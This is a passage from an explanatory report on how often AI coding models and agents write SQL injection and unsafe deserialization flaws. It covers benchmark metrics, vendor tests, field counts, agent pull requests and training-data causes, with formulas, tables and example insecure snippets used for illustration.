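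Manual reading is also too slow for large tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 380,800 programs to judge, so they used security tests and read samples only to explain the patterns they found.

### Scores that count working code

A function that always returns an empty list passes every security test but is useless, so a test that measures only security will give high scores to code that doesn't do the task. Running security and functional tests on the same answer and reporting the results together solves this problem.

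Suppose a tester collects *n* answers to each task. Of these, *p* work, and *b* both work and pass the security test. Peng and colleagues define func@k as the chance that at least one of *k* answers works, averaged over the tasks, and func-sec@k as the chance that at least one both works and is secure. Cannavale and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), added the functionality-security gap and the conditional vulnerability rate:

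```
func@k     = average over tasks of  1 - C(n-p, k) / C(n, k)
func-sec@k = average over tasks of  1 - C(n-b, k) / C(n, k)
gap at k   = func@k - func-sec@k
conditional vulnerability rate = (total p - total b) / total p
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*, so the fraction in the first line is the chance that none of *k* randomly chosen answers works. At k = 1, the formulas reduce to the average of *p/n* and the average of *b/n*.

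Here are invented results for three tasks with ten answers each:

| Task | Weakness | Work (*p*) | Work and are secure (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a user by name | CWE-89 | 10 | 9 |
| Load settings from YAML | CWE-502 | 8 | 2 |
| Load a saved cache | CWE-502 | 6 | 0 |

Here func@1 is 24/30, or 0.80, and func-sec@1 is 11/30, or 0.37. The difference, 0.43, is the share of all answers that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate counts only the answers that work, so it is 13/24, or 54%. It is also the easiest score to split by weakness, and in this example it is 10% for SQL injection and 86% for unsafe deserialization.

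At k = 5, every task is certain to have a working answer, so func@5 is 1. For the YAML task, the chance that five answers include no secure one is C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 0.22, so the task scores 0.78. The user search scores 1 and the cache scores 0. The average of the three, func-sec@5, is 0.59, so the gap between func@5 and func-sec@5 is 0.41.

The score at *k* = 1 applies to a developer who accepts the model's first answer. The score at a higher *k* shows whether the model can write a safe solution at all, but the developer still has to recognise which answer is safe.

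The gap also depends on the functional tests. If a tester adds the name `o'brien` to them, the apostrophe breaks the pasted query and the code fails. The flaw then lowers func@k and isn't counted in the gap. Peng and colleagues guard against this by writing insecure solutions for each task that must pass the functional tests.

SafeCoder shows why all this matters. It is a method of training a model further on secure code, and its creators had tested function and security on separate sets of tasks, where the trained model wrote much safer code and worked as well as before. Peng and colleagues tested function and security together:

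| CodeLlama 7B | func@1 | func-sec@1 | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.14 | 55% |
| With SafeCoder | 0.15 | 0.07 | 52% |

The trained model solved half as many of these tasks, and its working code was hardly any safer. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code.

### From Copilot to the models of 2026

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), one of the first large tests, found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote were vulnerable. In another early test, only 5 of 21 ChatGPT programs were secure without further prompting. These tests, like every benchmark here, don't measure how often models write vulnerable code in everyday programming, because testers choose tasks where a mistake is possible, and most code people write has no database query or file loader in it.

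Peng and colleagues ran CWEval on models from 2024. These are their results for the largest model in each family, with 100 answers per task. The last two columns follow from the first two:

| Model | func@1 | func-sec@1 | Gap | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 45% |
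| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 48% |

The first three models have the same gap, but Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote fewer working functions than GPT-4o, so a larger share of its working functions were insecure.

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues used the same tasks to test seven families of models, including those from Google and OpenAI and the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. They tested three successive releases from each family, plus the smaller, cheaper version where one existed. The newest models came out between February and August 2026.

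With one attempt per task (k = 1), the gap among the newest flagships ranges from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This means 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers worked but were insecure. With 50 attempts per task, the gap is smaller in every family but does not reach zero in any.

The improvement was uneven. GPT-5's gap was about 20 points narrower than GPT-4o's, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow it further. At k = 50, the second releases from Qwen, Z.ai (which makes GLM) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) all had wider gaps than the first, which suggests that the second models could no longer find any secure solution to some tasks.

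Smaller models can also write less secure code. Smaller and larger models from the same family differed significantly in 9 of 22 comparisons, and the smaller one had the wider gap in 8 of those 9. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, with a narrower gap than its larger counterpart. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 worst weaknesses.

Newer releases got worse on some weaknesses, including unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). On the CWE-502 tasks, nearly all the working code from the two newest DeepSeek models was insecure. Google's small models started out fully secure, then got worse and never fully recovered. GLM and MiniMax also got worse, but by less. Qwen got much worse at its second release and then recovered.

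The evidence for these regressions is thin, though. CWEval tests CWE-502 only in Python and JavaScript, and among working answers, all the failures came from Python, where the prompt itself imports PyYAML's unsafe loader. The results show that newer models still use an unsafe loader when the prompt imports it, but they don't show how the models would handle pickle or a saved neural network.

Model families differ in how often they write XPath injection, which is the same mistake as SQL injection in a language for searching XML files. OpenAI's newest models avoid it, and the newest Kimi and GLM flagships nearly always do. DeepSeek's models and Google's flagship still write it in most of their working answers. A model's record on SQL injection may not predict its record in less common query languages.

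CWEval's tasks were public before most of these models came out, so some models may have seen them in training, which could make the progress look larger than it is. Prior exposure can't explain the weaknesses that remained, such as log injection (CWE-117), where an attacker can use input to forge entries in a program's log. Nearly every model still fails that test almost every time.

### Veracode's scanner test

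Veracode has repeated the same test since July 2025, using 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). Each task is a function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing the missing code. Veracode checks that the completed function compiles and then scans it with its own static analysis tool.

The four weaknesses in Veracode's test are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (untrusted text that runs as code in a web page) and log injection. The test doesn't cover unsafe deserialization, but Santos de Moura and colleagues say much more about that flaw.

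| Round | SQL injection tasks passed | All tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 80.4% | 55% |
| Spring 2026 | 82% | 55% |
| July 2026 | 83% | 56% |
| October 2026 | 83.7% | 62% |

The figures come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, the July 2026 report and, for the last round, Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

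The overall pass rate depends mostly on which weaknesses Veracode chose to test. In July 2026, models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptography, 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. A model that never wrote SQL injection or weak cryptography but always wrote the other two would score 50%. For someone who reviews database code, the relevant figure is the 83% pass rate on SQL injection. That figure obscures Veracode's finding that many models do much worse in Java, even on SQL injection.

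The blogger Vonk found a discrepancy in the figures from the October round. The scores of the 18 new models average 62.1%, but the results for the four weaknesses average 50.4%. The two averages most likely cover different models. In the July report, the 56% average covers 11 new models, while at least some of the breakdowns cover every model in the series. Veracode had tested more than 150 models by spring 2026.

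If the SQL injection figure is also an average over the whole series, 18 new models can hardly change it. They would have had to pass roughly 95% of the SQL injection tasks to raise it from 82.5% to 83.7%. This rough estimate rests on a guess about Veracode's method, but the same guess predicts the average for the four weaknesses to within about a tenth of a point, so "83% and flat" probably understates how well the newest models do.

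Small differences between models mean little in this test. One task out of 80 is 1.25 points, and a model that would pass 55% of such tasks in the long run can easily score five or six points higher or lower by chance. Veracode (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had set a record of 73%, up from a previous high of 68%. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, so the new record was higher by less than one task.

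Veracode doesn't test whether the code works. It argues that a broken query with input pasted into it is still informative, because the model used the unsafe method. It acknowledges that an answer could pass by leaving the query out, but says this was extremely rare in the small subset of answers it read.

Veracode also has an interest in the result, since it sells the scanner used to check the code. It says it picked weaknesses that the scanner detects very accurately, which seems plausible for SQL injection. Its interest probably affects the advice more than the counts. Vonk points out that, according to the October post, a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner beats the best model without one.

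Checkmarx, another company that sells code scanners, funded a test of four models on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

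These results are far worse than those on CWEval, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on both. A score is therefore only meaningful if the benchmark is named. On CWEval, the model's code worked 94% of the time and about 66% of its answers were also secure, compared with at most 36% on the 200 tasks.

### Whole applications and coding agents

A single function leaves out most of what surrounds a query in a real program. In the BaxBench benchmark, the model writes a complete backend (the server side of a web application). The testers first check that the backend works, then attack it as a stranger on the internet would.

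For the user search, an end-to-end attack might start the application, create accounts for alice and bob, send a search request containing `x' OR 'a'='a` and check whether alice's record comes back. This test works however the code builds its queries, including through an ORM. It can miss flaws in parts of the application that the attacks never reach, but a successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw.

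According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, BaxBench's attacks succeed against around half of the applications that work. This conditional vulnerability rate of about 50% isn't comparable with a rate for single functions, because an application has many places where a flaw can occur, and one is enough to make it vulnerable. The figure also covers all the attacks together, so it doesn't show how many of the applications had SQL injection.

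Coding agents did well on SQL injection in one widely quoted test. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, in December 2025 the security firm Tenzai had five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three applications from identical prompts. According to the blog xhack-net, the 15 applications had 69 vulnerabilities in total, with 13 to 16 for each agent, and the original report is Ori David's *Bad Vibes*, published in January 2026.

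According to a talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), apparently by the same testers, none of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection, because the agents consistently used parameterised queries. There was no exploitable cross-site scripting either, but that is less reassuring, because the agents often failed to clean the input and the web frameworks they used made it harmless.

Zero in 15 is weak evidence of a low rate. Even if the 15 applications were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. They weren't fully independent, because they used only three designs. All of them were also new projects, so the model had no existing unsafe queries to copy.

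Results on existing projects look much worse. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* used SusVibes, a benchmark of realistic development tasks, and found vulnerabilities in about 83% of the code the best agents wrote. Endor Labs sells security tools too. The 83% figure covers every kind of vulnerability, so it doesn't contradict the Tenzai test. An agent could use placeholders in every query and still fail to check whether a user is allowed to see a record.

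### Whether newer models are safer

Cannavale and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval and concluded that models become "smarter, but not safer". They found that the gap narrowed for GPT (from 0.36 to 0.14 at k = 1) and Claude, but not significantly for Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues concluded that newer models are safer in absolute terms, because every family's newest release wrote more working and secure code than its oldest.

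The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Their GPT results are close, with the gap falling from 0.30 to 0.13 in the later study, and both found log injection nearly everywhere. Their conclusions differ partly because they tested different models. Llama was the only open-weight family (one whose trained model anyone can download) in the first study. All five open-weight families in the second narrowed the gap for at least one value of *k*, so Llama's results don't represent open-weight models in general.

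How much safer Google's models have become depends on the measure. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of answers that work rose from 69% to 94%. The gap fell only from 0.31 to 0.28, but the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the gap divided by the share of answers that work, fell from about 45% to about 30%.

The conditional rate is more useful to a reviewer, because code that doesn't work rarely reaches review. By that measure, Google's newer model is clearly safer, though nearly a third of its working answers on these tasks are still insecure. The gap, which measures how often a request to the model produces code that works but is insecure, has barely changed because the newer model produces so much more working code.

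Neither measure covers a switch from one model to another. Several model families got worse with their second release, and some weaknesses returned after an earlier model had nearly eliminated them. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the security checks after every change of model. For the two flaws here, that could be as simple as running the `find_user` and `load_settings` tests above on a hundred answers each from the old and new models.

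## How often the flaws appear in code people use

SQL injection and unsafe deserialization are both rare in the code that people get from models or add to their projects. In ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, for example, a scanner flagged possible SQL injection in 45 of 60,451 Python snippets. But most of those snippets don't query a database. The scanner flagged about 5% of those that do.

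### How a field count is made

To estimate how often these flaws appear in code people use, researchers have to find code that a model wrote, scan it for flaws, and divide the number they find by some measure of the amount of code.

The simplest way to find machine-generated code is to look for comments that credit a model. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT". CodeQL found at least one weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the resulting 7,117 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. That figure covers 77 types of weakness, including SQL injection.

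Few people write comments that credit a model for code, and Schreiber and Tippe suspect that students and less experienced developers write more than their share. A comment also doesn't show where the model's code ends. In half of the flawed files, the first flaw was more than about 43 lines below the comment, so a person may have written some of the flawed lines. They also had to discard 280 files because their search had matched the word "from" in an import statement.

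Many coding agents leave a signature in their Git commits, which are saved changes to the code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, combined several kinds of clue and counted 850,157 commits by Claude Code. The true number may be higher, because some commits contain none of the clues. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that Git records whatever authorship the committer declares, and that a tool's name can also be a person's, such as Claude or Devin. Code copied from a chat window usually has no signature.

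Researchers can also use an automatic detector to identify AI-written code, as *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) does. A detector can find code that isn't labeled as AI-written, but its mistakes affect the results. In that study, the weaknesses with the highest share of AI-written files were CWE-1236 (50.7%) and CWE-916 (43.1%), neither of which is SQL injection or unsafe deserialization.

Recorded conversations and agent sessions contain the model's own output, so it is mostly clear which code the model wrote. But they also include code that nobody used. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 59.4% of the code agents produced reached a commit. Agents rewrote some of the rest, and users discarded or changed the remainder.

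Scanners introduce the errors described earlier, such as false alarms and wrong CWE labels. They also find no flaws in code they can't parse, so a model that writes broken code can look safe.

### SQL and file loading in ChatGPT conversations

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. About three quarters of the conversations with code used versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest used early versions of GPT-4. People now use much newer models, which, in tests, rarely write code vulnerable to SQL injection.

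The table shows how many snippets contained SQL or deserialization code and how many of those the scanner flagged. The last column leaves out the matches for XML parsers and gRPC connections, which don't involve loading objects.

| Language | Snippets with SQL | Flagged for SQL injection | Snippets with deserialization | Flagged for unsafe loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 124 | 3 (2.4%) | 56 | 0 |
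| Java | 223 | 4 (1.8%) | 273 | at most 22 (8.1%) |
| JavaScript | 163 | 2 (1.2%) | 463 | 0 |
| PHP | 183 | 7 (3.8%) | no rules | no rules |
| Python | 883 | 45 (5.1%) | 2,258 | 2 (0.1%) |

The percentages come from dividing the counts. Khanmohammadi and colleagues give 12.5% for PHP and 5.4% for Python, which don't match their own snippet counts.

The Python figure for SQL depends almost entirely on one rule, which flags raw SQL text in calls to the SQLAlchemy library and matched 42 of the 45 snippets. If that rule is too strict, the true rate is much lower. A chat snippet doesn't show whether an outsider would control the value, so these are weaknesses but not necessarily vulnerabilities.

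The Python figure for deserialization looks too low. All three matches came from a rule for `marshal`, a module that resembles `pickle`, and no rule for `pickle` or PyYAML matched any of the 2,258 snippets. It is more likely that the rules require something short snippets lack, such as a visible web request, than that ChatGPT avoided both libraries. In Java, the scanner did flag object loading. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no security checks in the flagged programs, and ChatGPT never mentioned the risk in those conversations.

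### The same count with different denominators

The scanner made 99 SQL injection matches in those 45 Python snippets. Depending on the denominator, SQL injection can look negligible or like the main problem:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many Python snippets have the flaw? | 45 of 60,451 | 0.07% |
| How many Python snippets with SQL have it? | 45 of 883 | 5.1% |
| How many matches are there per 1,000 lines of Python? | 99 in about 1.6 million lines | 0.06 |
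| What share of the Python findings is SQL injection? | 99 of 178 | 56% |

The 178 findings cover the four groups of weaknesses that Khanmohammadi and colleagues report for Python: SQL injection, weak hashing and encryption, weak random numbers, and deserialization.

The 5.1% figure is the most useful for a reviewer checking a generated query, and it is also the closest to what a controlled test measures. The 0.07% figure is more useful for estimating how many flawed files a large body of generated code contains, but only if that code has as few database queries as the chat snippets did, and a web shop's code would have many more.

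The 56% share of findings is the least useful figure for judging how safely the model writes queries. It would fall if the model made more encryption mistakes or the researchers added rules for other weaknesses, even if the model's SQL stayed the same. Many reports on generated code still rank weaknesses by their share of findings.

### Changes that coding agents propose

On GitHub, a developer or a coding agent can propose a change by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers then merge or reject. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests by five agents to projects with more than 100 stars. They filtered these with security keywords and then with a language model, and kept 675 that concerned security. They scanned each project before and after the change with Semgrep, a static analysis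 tool that matches patterns in source code, and counted only the new findings.

Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one finding. Of the 853 findings, 17 were SQL injection. Deserialization flaws also appeared, with ten findings or fewer. The SQL injection findings came from at most 17 pull requests, or 2.5% of the total.

Security-related pull requests are an unusual sample. One that repairs an SQL injection has to change a query, so it has more chances to introduce a flaw than one that changes a web page's colours. The other 32,921 pull requests could have a lower rate of flaws, but Rabbi and colleagues didn't scan them.

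Much of the flawed code never became part of a project. At least 421 of the 853 findings, nearly half, were in GitHub Copilot pull requests that maintainers had rejected. One rejected pull request had 109 findings. The total number of findings therefore reflects a few very bad proposals more than the code that people run.

Review didn't reliably filter out the flaws. Rabbi and colleagues' percentages for each agent work out to 51 flagged pull requests among the 354 merged (14%) and 29 among the 219 closed without merging (13%). Maintainers seem to have decided mostly for other reasons, such as missing tests or inactive discussions.

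Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, scanned 4,762 pull requests that nobody commented on in popular Python projects. Of these, 98.53% left the total number of security findings unchanged, and about 70 raised or lowered it. A pull request that introduces one flaw and fixes another also leaves the total unchanged, so the 98.53% could still include new flaws.

Unsafe deserialization was both the most commonly introduced and the most commonly fixed weakness in merged Copilot pull requests (9.09%) and rejected Cursor pull requests (6.67%). Each percentage may reflect a single case, since the smallest counts that fit them are 1 in 11 and 1 in 15. Codex opened 4,557 of the pull requests, while the other four agents, including Copilot and Cursor, opened only 205 in total.

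In both groups, the percentage that introduced the flaw was exactly the same as the percentage that fixed it. Hasan and colleagues checked these cases by hand and concluded that the match was probably a coincidence. Another possibility is that an agent moved or rewrote an existing call to an unsafe loader. A before-and-after comparison could then count the old line as a fix and the new line as a new flaw, although the program's safety had not changed.

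### Recorded agent sessions

Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from developers who had installed a tool by Entire.io that records what coding agents do and links it to the resulting commits. Their September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The recordings show which lines the agent wrote, so researchers don't have to guess this from signatures or comments.

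They sorted the sessions by who wrote the committed code, ran Semgrep before and after each commit, and counted the new findings:

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 25.0% | 0.12 |
| The person and the agent | 33.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent (more than 99% of lines) | 41.1% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues call the last group vibe coding and conclude that it introduces about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as human coding. This ratio doesn't apply to SQL injection specifically. A third of all new findings came from a single rule about the settings of GitHub's automated builds, which flags outside components whose version can change without notice. Another 13% came from a rule about file paths in JavaScript. SQL injection was among the many less common findings.

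Measuring findings per added line may also exaggerate the difference. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the rate for code written only by people. This is possible only if commits written by agents contain at most about 6% of the added lines, although they come from 41% of the sessions, so some human commits must be very large. People often commit whole libraries or generated files, which add thousands of lines and few findings, and this would make human code look safer per line than it is.

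The sessions come from developers who chose to publish them, and about 16% come from Entire.io's own repository. Roughly 69% used Claude Code. The data don't include sessions in which the user gave up and committed nothing.

### Comparison with human code

A field count of generated code can't show whether people would have done better. In September 2026, researchers published a comparison that addresses this. They took about 285,000 Python functions, 222,000 Java functions and 280,000 C functions written by people, had language models write their own versions, and ran Semgrep on all of them. The Python and Java results for the two flaws are below, with figures above a thousand rounded to the nearest hundred:

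| Findings | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Python, unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| Java, SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1,200 | 1,900 | 2,700 | 903 |
| Java, unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 247 | 1,100 | not in its top ten | 458 |

In Python, people and models had almost the same rate of SQL injection, about four findings per 1,000 functions, but the models did somewhat worse on unsafe deserialization. Results varied much more in Java, where DeepSeek-Coder's code had more than twice as many SQL injection findings as human-written code, while Qwen's had a quarter fewer. ChatGPT's Java code had over four times as many deserialization findings as human-written code. In C, neither flaw was among the ten most common weaknesses.

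A model's overall security record is a poor guide to these two flaws. In Python, 8.0% of ChatGPT's functions had at least one finding, compared with 5.6% of human-written functions. Much of that difference came from operating-system commands (CWE-78), with about 13,400 findings for ChatGPT and 2,200 for people. SQL injection made up 3.2% of ChatGPT's findings and 4.7% of the human findings, so comparing shares would make ChatGPT look better at avoiding SQL injection even though it had slightly more such findings.

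The comparison is not quite fair to the models. The human functions were part of real projects, where other people may have reviewed and corrected them, while the models' versions are closer to first drafts. The C results, however, are also biased in the models' favor. Qwen had the fewest flawed C functions, but about 16% of its C code was broken or incomplete, compared with 4% of the human code, and Semgrep can't find flaws in functions it can't parse.

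Schreiber and Tippe cite two earlier studies that compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. In the one by Perry and colleagues, first released in 2022, participants who used OpenAI's Codex (then a code-completion model, not the present agent) introduced more vulnerabilities than the control group and were more confident in their solutions. Sandoval and colleagues found only a small effect, with assisted participants introducing critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the control group.

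### Published vulnerabilities

Unlike a scanner finding, which may never matter in practice, a published vulnerability has been confirmed in a real product. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. By March 24, 2026, it had found 78, 43 of them rated critical or high.

The Vibe Security Radar team describes how the tracker works backwards from each published vulnerability:

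1. It finds the commit that fixed the flaw.
2. It uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flawed code.
3. It checks that commit for the signature of one of 40 AI coding tools.
4. It asks a language model whether the commit really caused the vulnerability.

The tracker had scanned 46,831 security advisories, so the 78 are about 0.2% of the total. But it can only trace advisories that have a fix, which were 24% of the total, and the 78 are about 0.7% of those. Both figures underestimate AI's share because the tracker misses any AI-written code without a signature. It also leaves out closed-source software, where nobody outside the company can see the commits.

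The project's front page gives totals by month and severity but not by type of weakness, so it doesn't show what share are SQL injection or unsafe deserialization. None of the ten most recent entries is either flaw. They include two ways around an authorization check, a media download feature that could write files outside its intended folder, and a PDF library that ran out of memory on a crafted file. Ten entries are weak evidence, though, because even if a quarter of all the entries were one of the two flaws, a random ten would contain neither about one time in 18.

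According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the tracker counted 6 new AI-linked vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The count would rise if more developers used agents that sign their commits, or if researchers looked harder for flaws in those projects, so the increase doesn't show that generated code became less safe.

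## Why models learn the unsafe call

A code model learns how likely each call is from its training code, so it writes unsafe calls partly because people have often written them. This explains unsafe loaders better than SQL injection, because models now use placeholders in SQL queries more often than many of the people whose code they learned from.

### Unsafe calls in public code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, suggested that a model can pick up "bad habits" from its training data. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues counted some of these habits by running Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. Unsafe deserialization was the most common security flaw, and SQL injection was in the top five. By their percentages, roughly 10,500 functions had unsafe deserialization, or one in 420.

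Code that people publish as examples has similar problems. Rahman, Rahman and Williams (2019), in *Share, But Be Aware*, found SQL built from input in 0.50% of 5,822 Python Gists, which are short pieces of code shared on GitHub. They did not count `yaml.load`. Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019), in *Snakes in Paradise?*, found an insecure practice of some kind in 7.1% of 44,966 Python answers on Stack Overflow, and in 9.8% of the accepted ones. *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026) reports that security problems are more common in the site's SQL snippets and rare in its Java snippets.

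Which flaw is most common depends on the scanner. Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, scanned three older training sets with Bandit and found neither SQL injection nor unsafe deserialization among the most common flaws. But Bandit reports every `assert` statement, and those made up 75% of the findings in one of the sets.

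### From frequency to probability

How often a model writes an unsafe call depends mostly on how common that call is in training examples of the same task, so the overall rate of one function in 420 is the wrong fraction for predicting it. Suppose a training set has a million functions, of which 700 load a YAML file with `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)` and 300 load one with `yaml.safe_load(f)`. A scanner would find unsafe YAML loading in 0.07% of the functions. But a model asked to load a YAML file has mostly those 1,000 examples to go on. If it reproduces their proportions, it writes the unsafe call 70% of the time.

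The software that picks each token can make this worse. It usually has a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

```
P(unsafe) = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))
```

| Temperature | Chance of the unsafe call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

At a low temperature, a model almost always writes whichever form is more common in its training data, even if the majority is modest. This also favors safe code when that is the majority, so a model that has seen placeholders in 70% of queries will write them almost every time.

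The 70% can't be calculated from the counts above, because they show how many functions are unsafe but not how many do the same job safely. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, comes closer by comparing Stack Overflow answers with models' answers to the same database tasks. Half of the Stack Overflow answers used placeholders, as did 88% of the models' answers. About 12% of the Stack Overflow answers joined input to the query text, while none of the models' answers did. The Stack Overflow figures are rough because they come from at most 16 answers, but a model that only copied Stack Overflow would not have done this well. Models also learn from documentation, finished projects, and later training that shapes their answers.

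### Removing the flawed code

The best evidence that the training data matter comes from an experiment by Improta and colleagues. They fine-tuned two copies of a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model already trained on a huge collection of code. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. They trained one copy on all 4.4 million functions and the other on only those that Semgrep could parse and did not flag. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions.

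| | Before fine-tuning | All functions | Cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated functions with a quality problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Problems found | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Of these, security problems (approximate) | 5,100 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| Share of 164 test problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data removed more than two thirds of the problems without a significant loss of working code. The two copies of the model differed only in their training data, so this is direct evidence that the data caused many of the problems. Security problems fell by only about 45%, probably in part because nobody had cleaned the much larger dataset the model learned from first.

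Improta and colleagues tested one small model in one language, and they don't give separate figures for SQL injection and unsafe deserialization in the generated code. The training data don't explain every mistake. For example, the model fine-tuned on all of the data often left the parentheses off a function call, an error that is rare in the code it learned from.

Translation experiments offer some evidence that models reproduce weak patterns learned in training. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) describes experiments in which models translated programs from one language to another. The weak patterns in the results resembled those the models had learned for the target language and did not come from the original programs. According to the same paper, the 2022 study by Siddiq and colleagues found similar problems in training data and model output but did not test whether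 one caused the other.

### Code that is older than its library

Libraries change their defaults, but code written before the change stays online and in training sets. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in generated code, gives the example of `urllib2`, a module that fetched web pages in Python 2 but no longer exists in Python 3. It appears in training code and then in a model's answer.

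With loaders, the oldest code isn't always the most dangerous. A tutorial from 2018 might contain these lines:

```python
config = yaml.load(f)
weights = torch.load(path)
```

Both were unsafe when the tutorial came out, but on current versions the first fails and the second uses the restricted loader. The code to worry about is what people wrote after the defaults changed, to make old files or old scripts work again:

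```python
config = yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)
weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=False)
```

These lines are unsafe on every version that accepts them. A model trained on code of all ages has seen the old call, the safe replacement and the unsafe workaround, often with no sign of which library version each was written for.

The evidence that models learn unsafe calls from old training code is indirect. Rashidi thinks that popular Stack Overflow answers do worse partly because many predate current advice, which would also explain why models, with more recent material to learn from, do better. A direct test would be to train one model on code written before a library changed its default and another on code written after, then compare the loaders they use. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

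The mix of code is also changing because models now write some of it. Ji and colleagues warn that insecure generated code ends up in open-source projects and then in the training data of later models. Generated code might improve the SQL in that data if it uses placeholders more often than older human-written queries do. Unsafe loading is a bigger concern because models did somewhat worse than people in the large comparison of Python functions.

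### Tests that both versions pass

After learning from public code, code models usually get further training. In one common method, the model writes many answers to a programming problem, software tests them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. Ji and colleagues argue that developers often train models to do well on tests of whether code works and seldom on security, which may make security a lower priority. They don't report an experiment to test this.

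Public rankings create the same incentive. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, coding leaderboards rank models mainly by functional tests. Each open-weight flagship model they studied was among the strongest of its kind on such benchmarks when it came out, yet all of them wrote working code that failed security tests.

If the safe and unsafe versions both pass every test, this kind of training can't distinguish them, and the model roughly keeps its earlier habits. But a small difference in pass rates could add up. Suppose a model uses an unsafe YAML loader in 60 of 100 answers, all of which pass, and a safe loader in the other 40. One in ten of the safe answers fails because a test file contains a tag that the safe loader rejects. The passing answers are then 60 unsafe and 36 safe, so the unsafe share rises to 62.5%. If each round starts from the previous round's passing mix, the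 unsafe share reaches 81% after ten rounds.

A single apostrophe in the test data breaks a SQL query built by pasting in values, so testing favours the safe version. With loaders, testing favours the unsafe version, because it accepts everything the safe one does and more. This may help explain why SQL injection has become rarer in single-function tests while unsafe loading has persisted in Python. The explanation is inferred from how the calls behave, and only a training experiment could show how much the effect matters in practice.

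Larger models don't necessarily write safer code. The Codex paper found no consistent link between a model's size and how often it wrote insecure code, and interpreted this as a sign that the problem came more from the training objective than from the model's capability. Veracode found only a two-point difference between its groups of small and large models.

### Whether safe queries are a surface pattern

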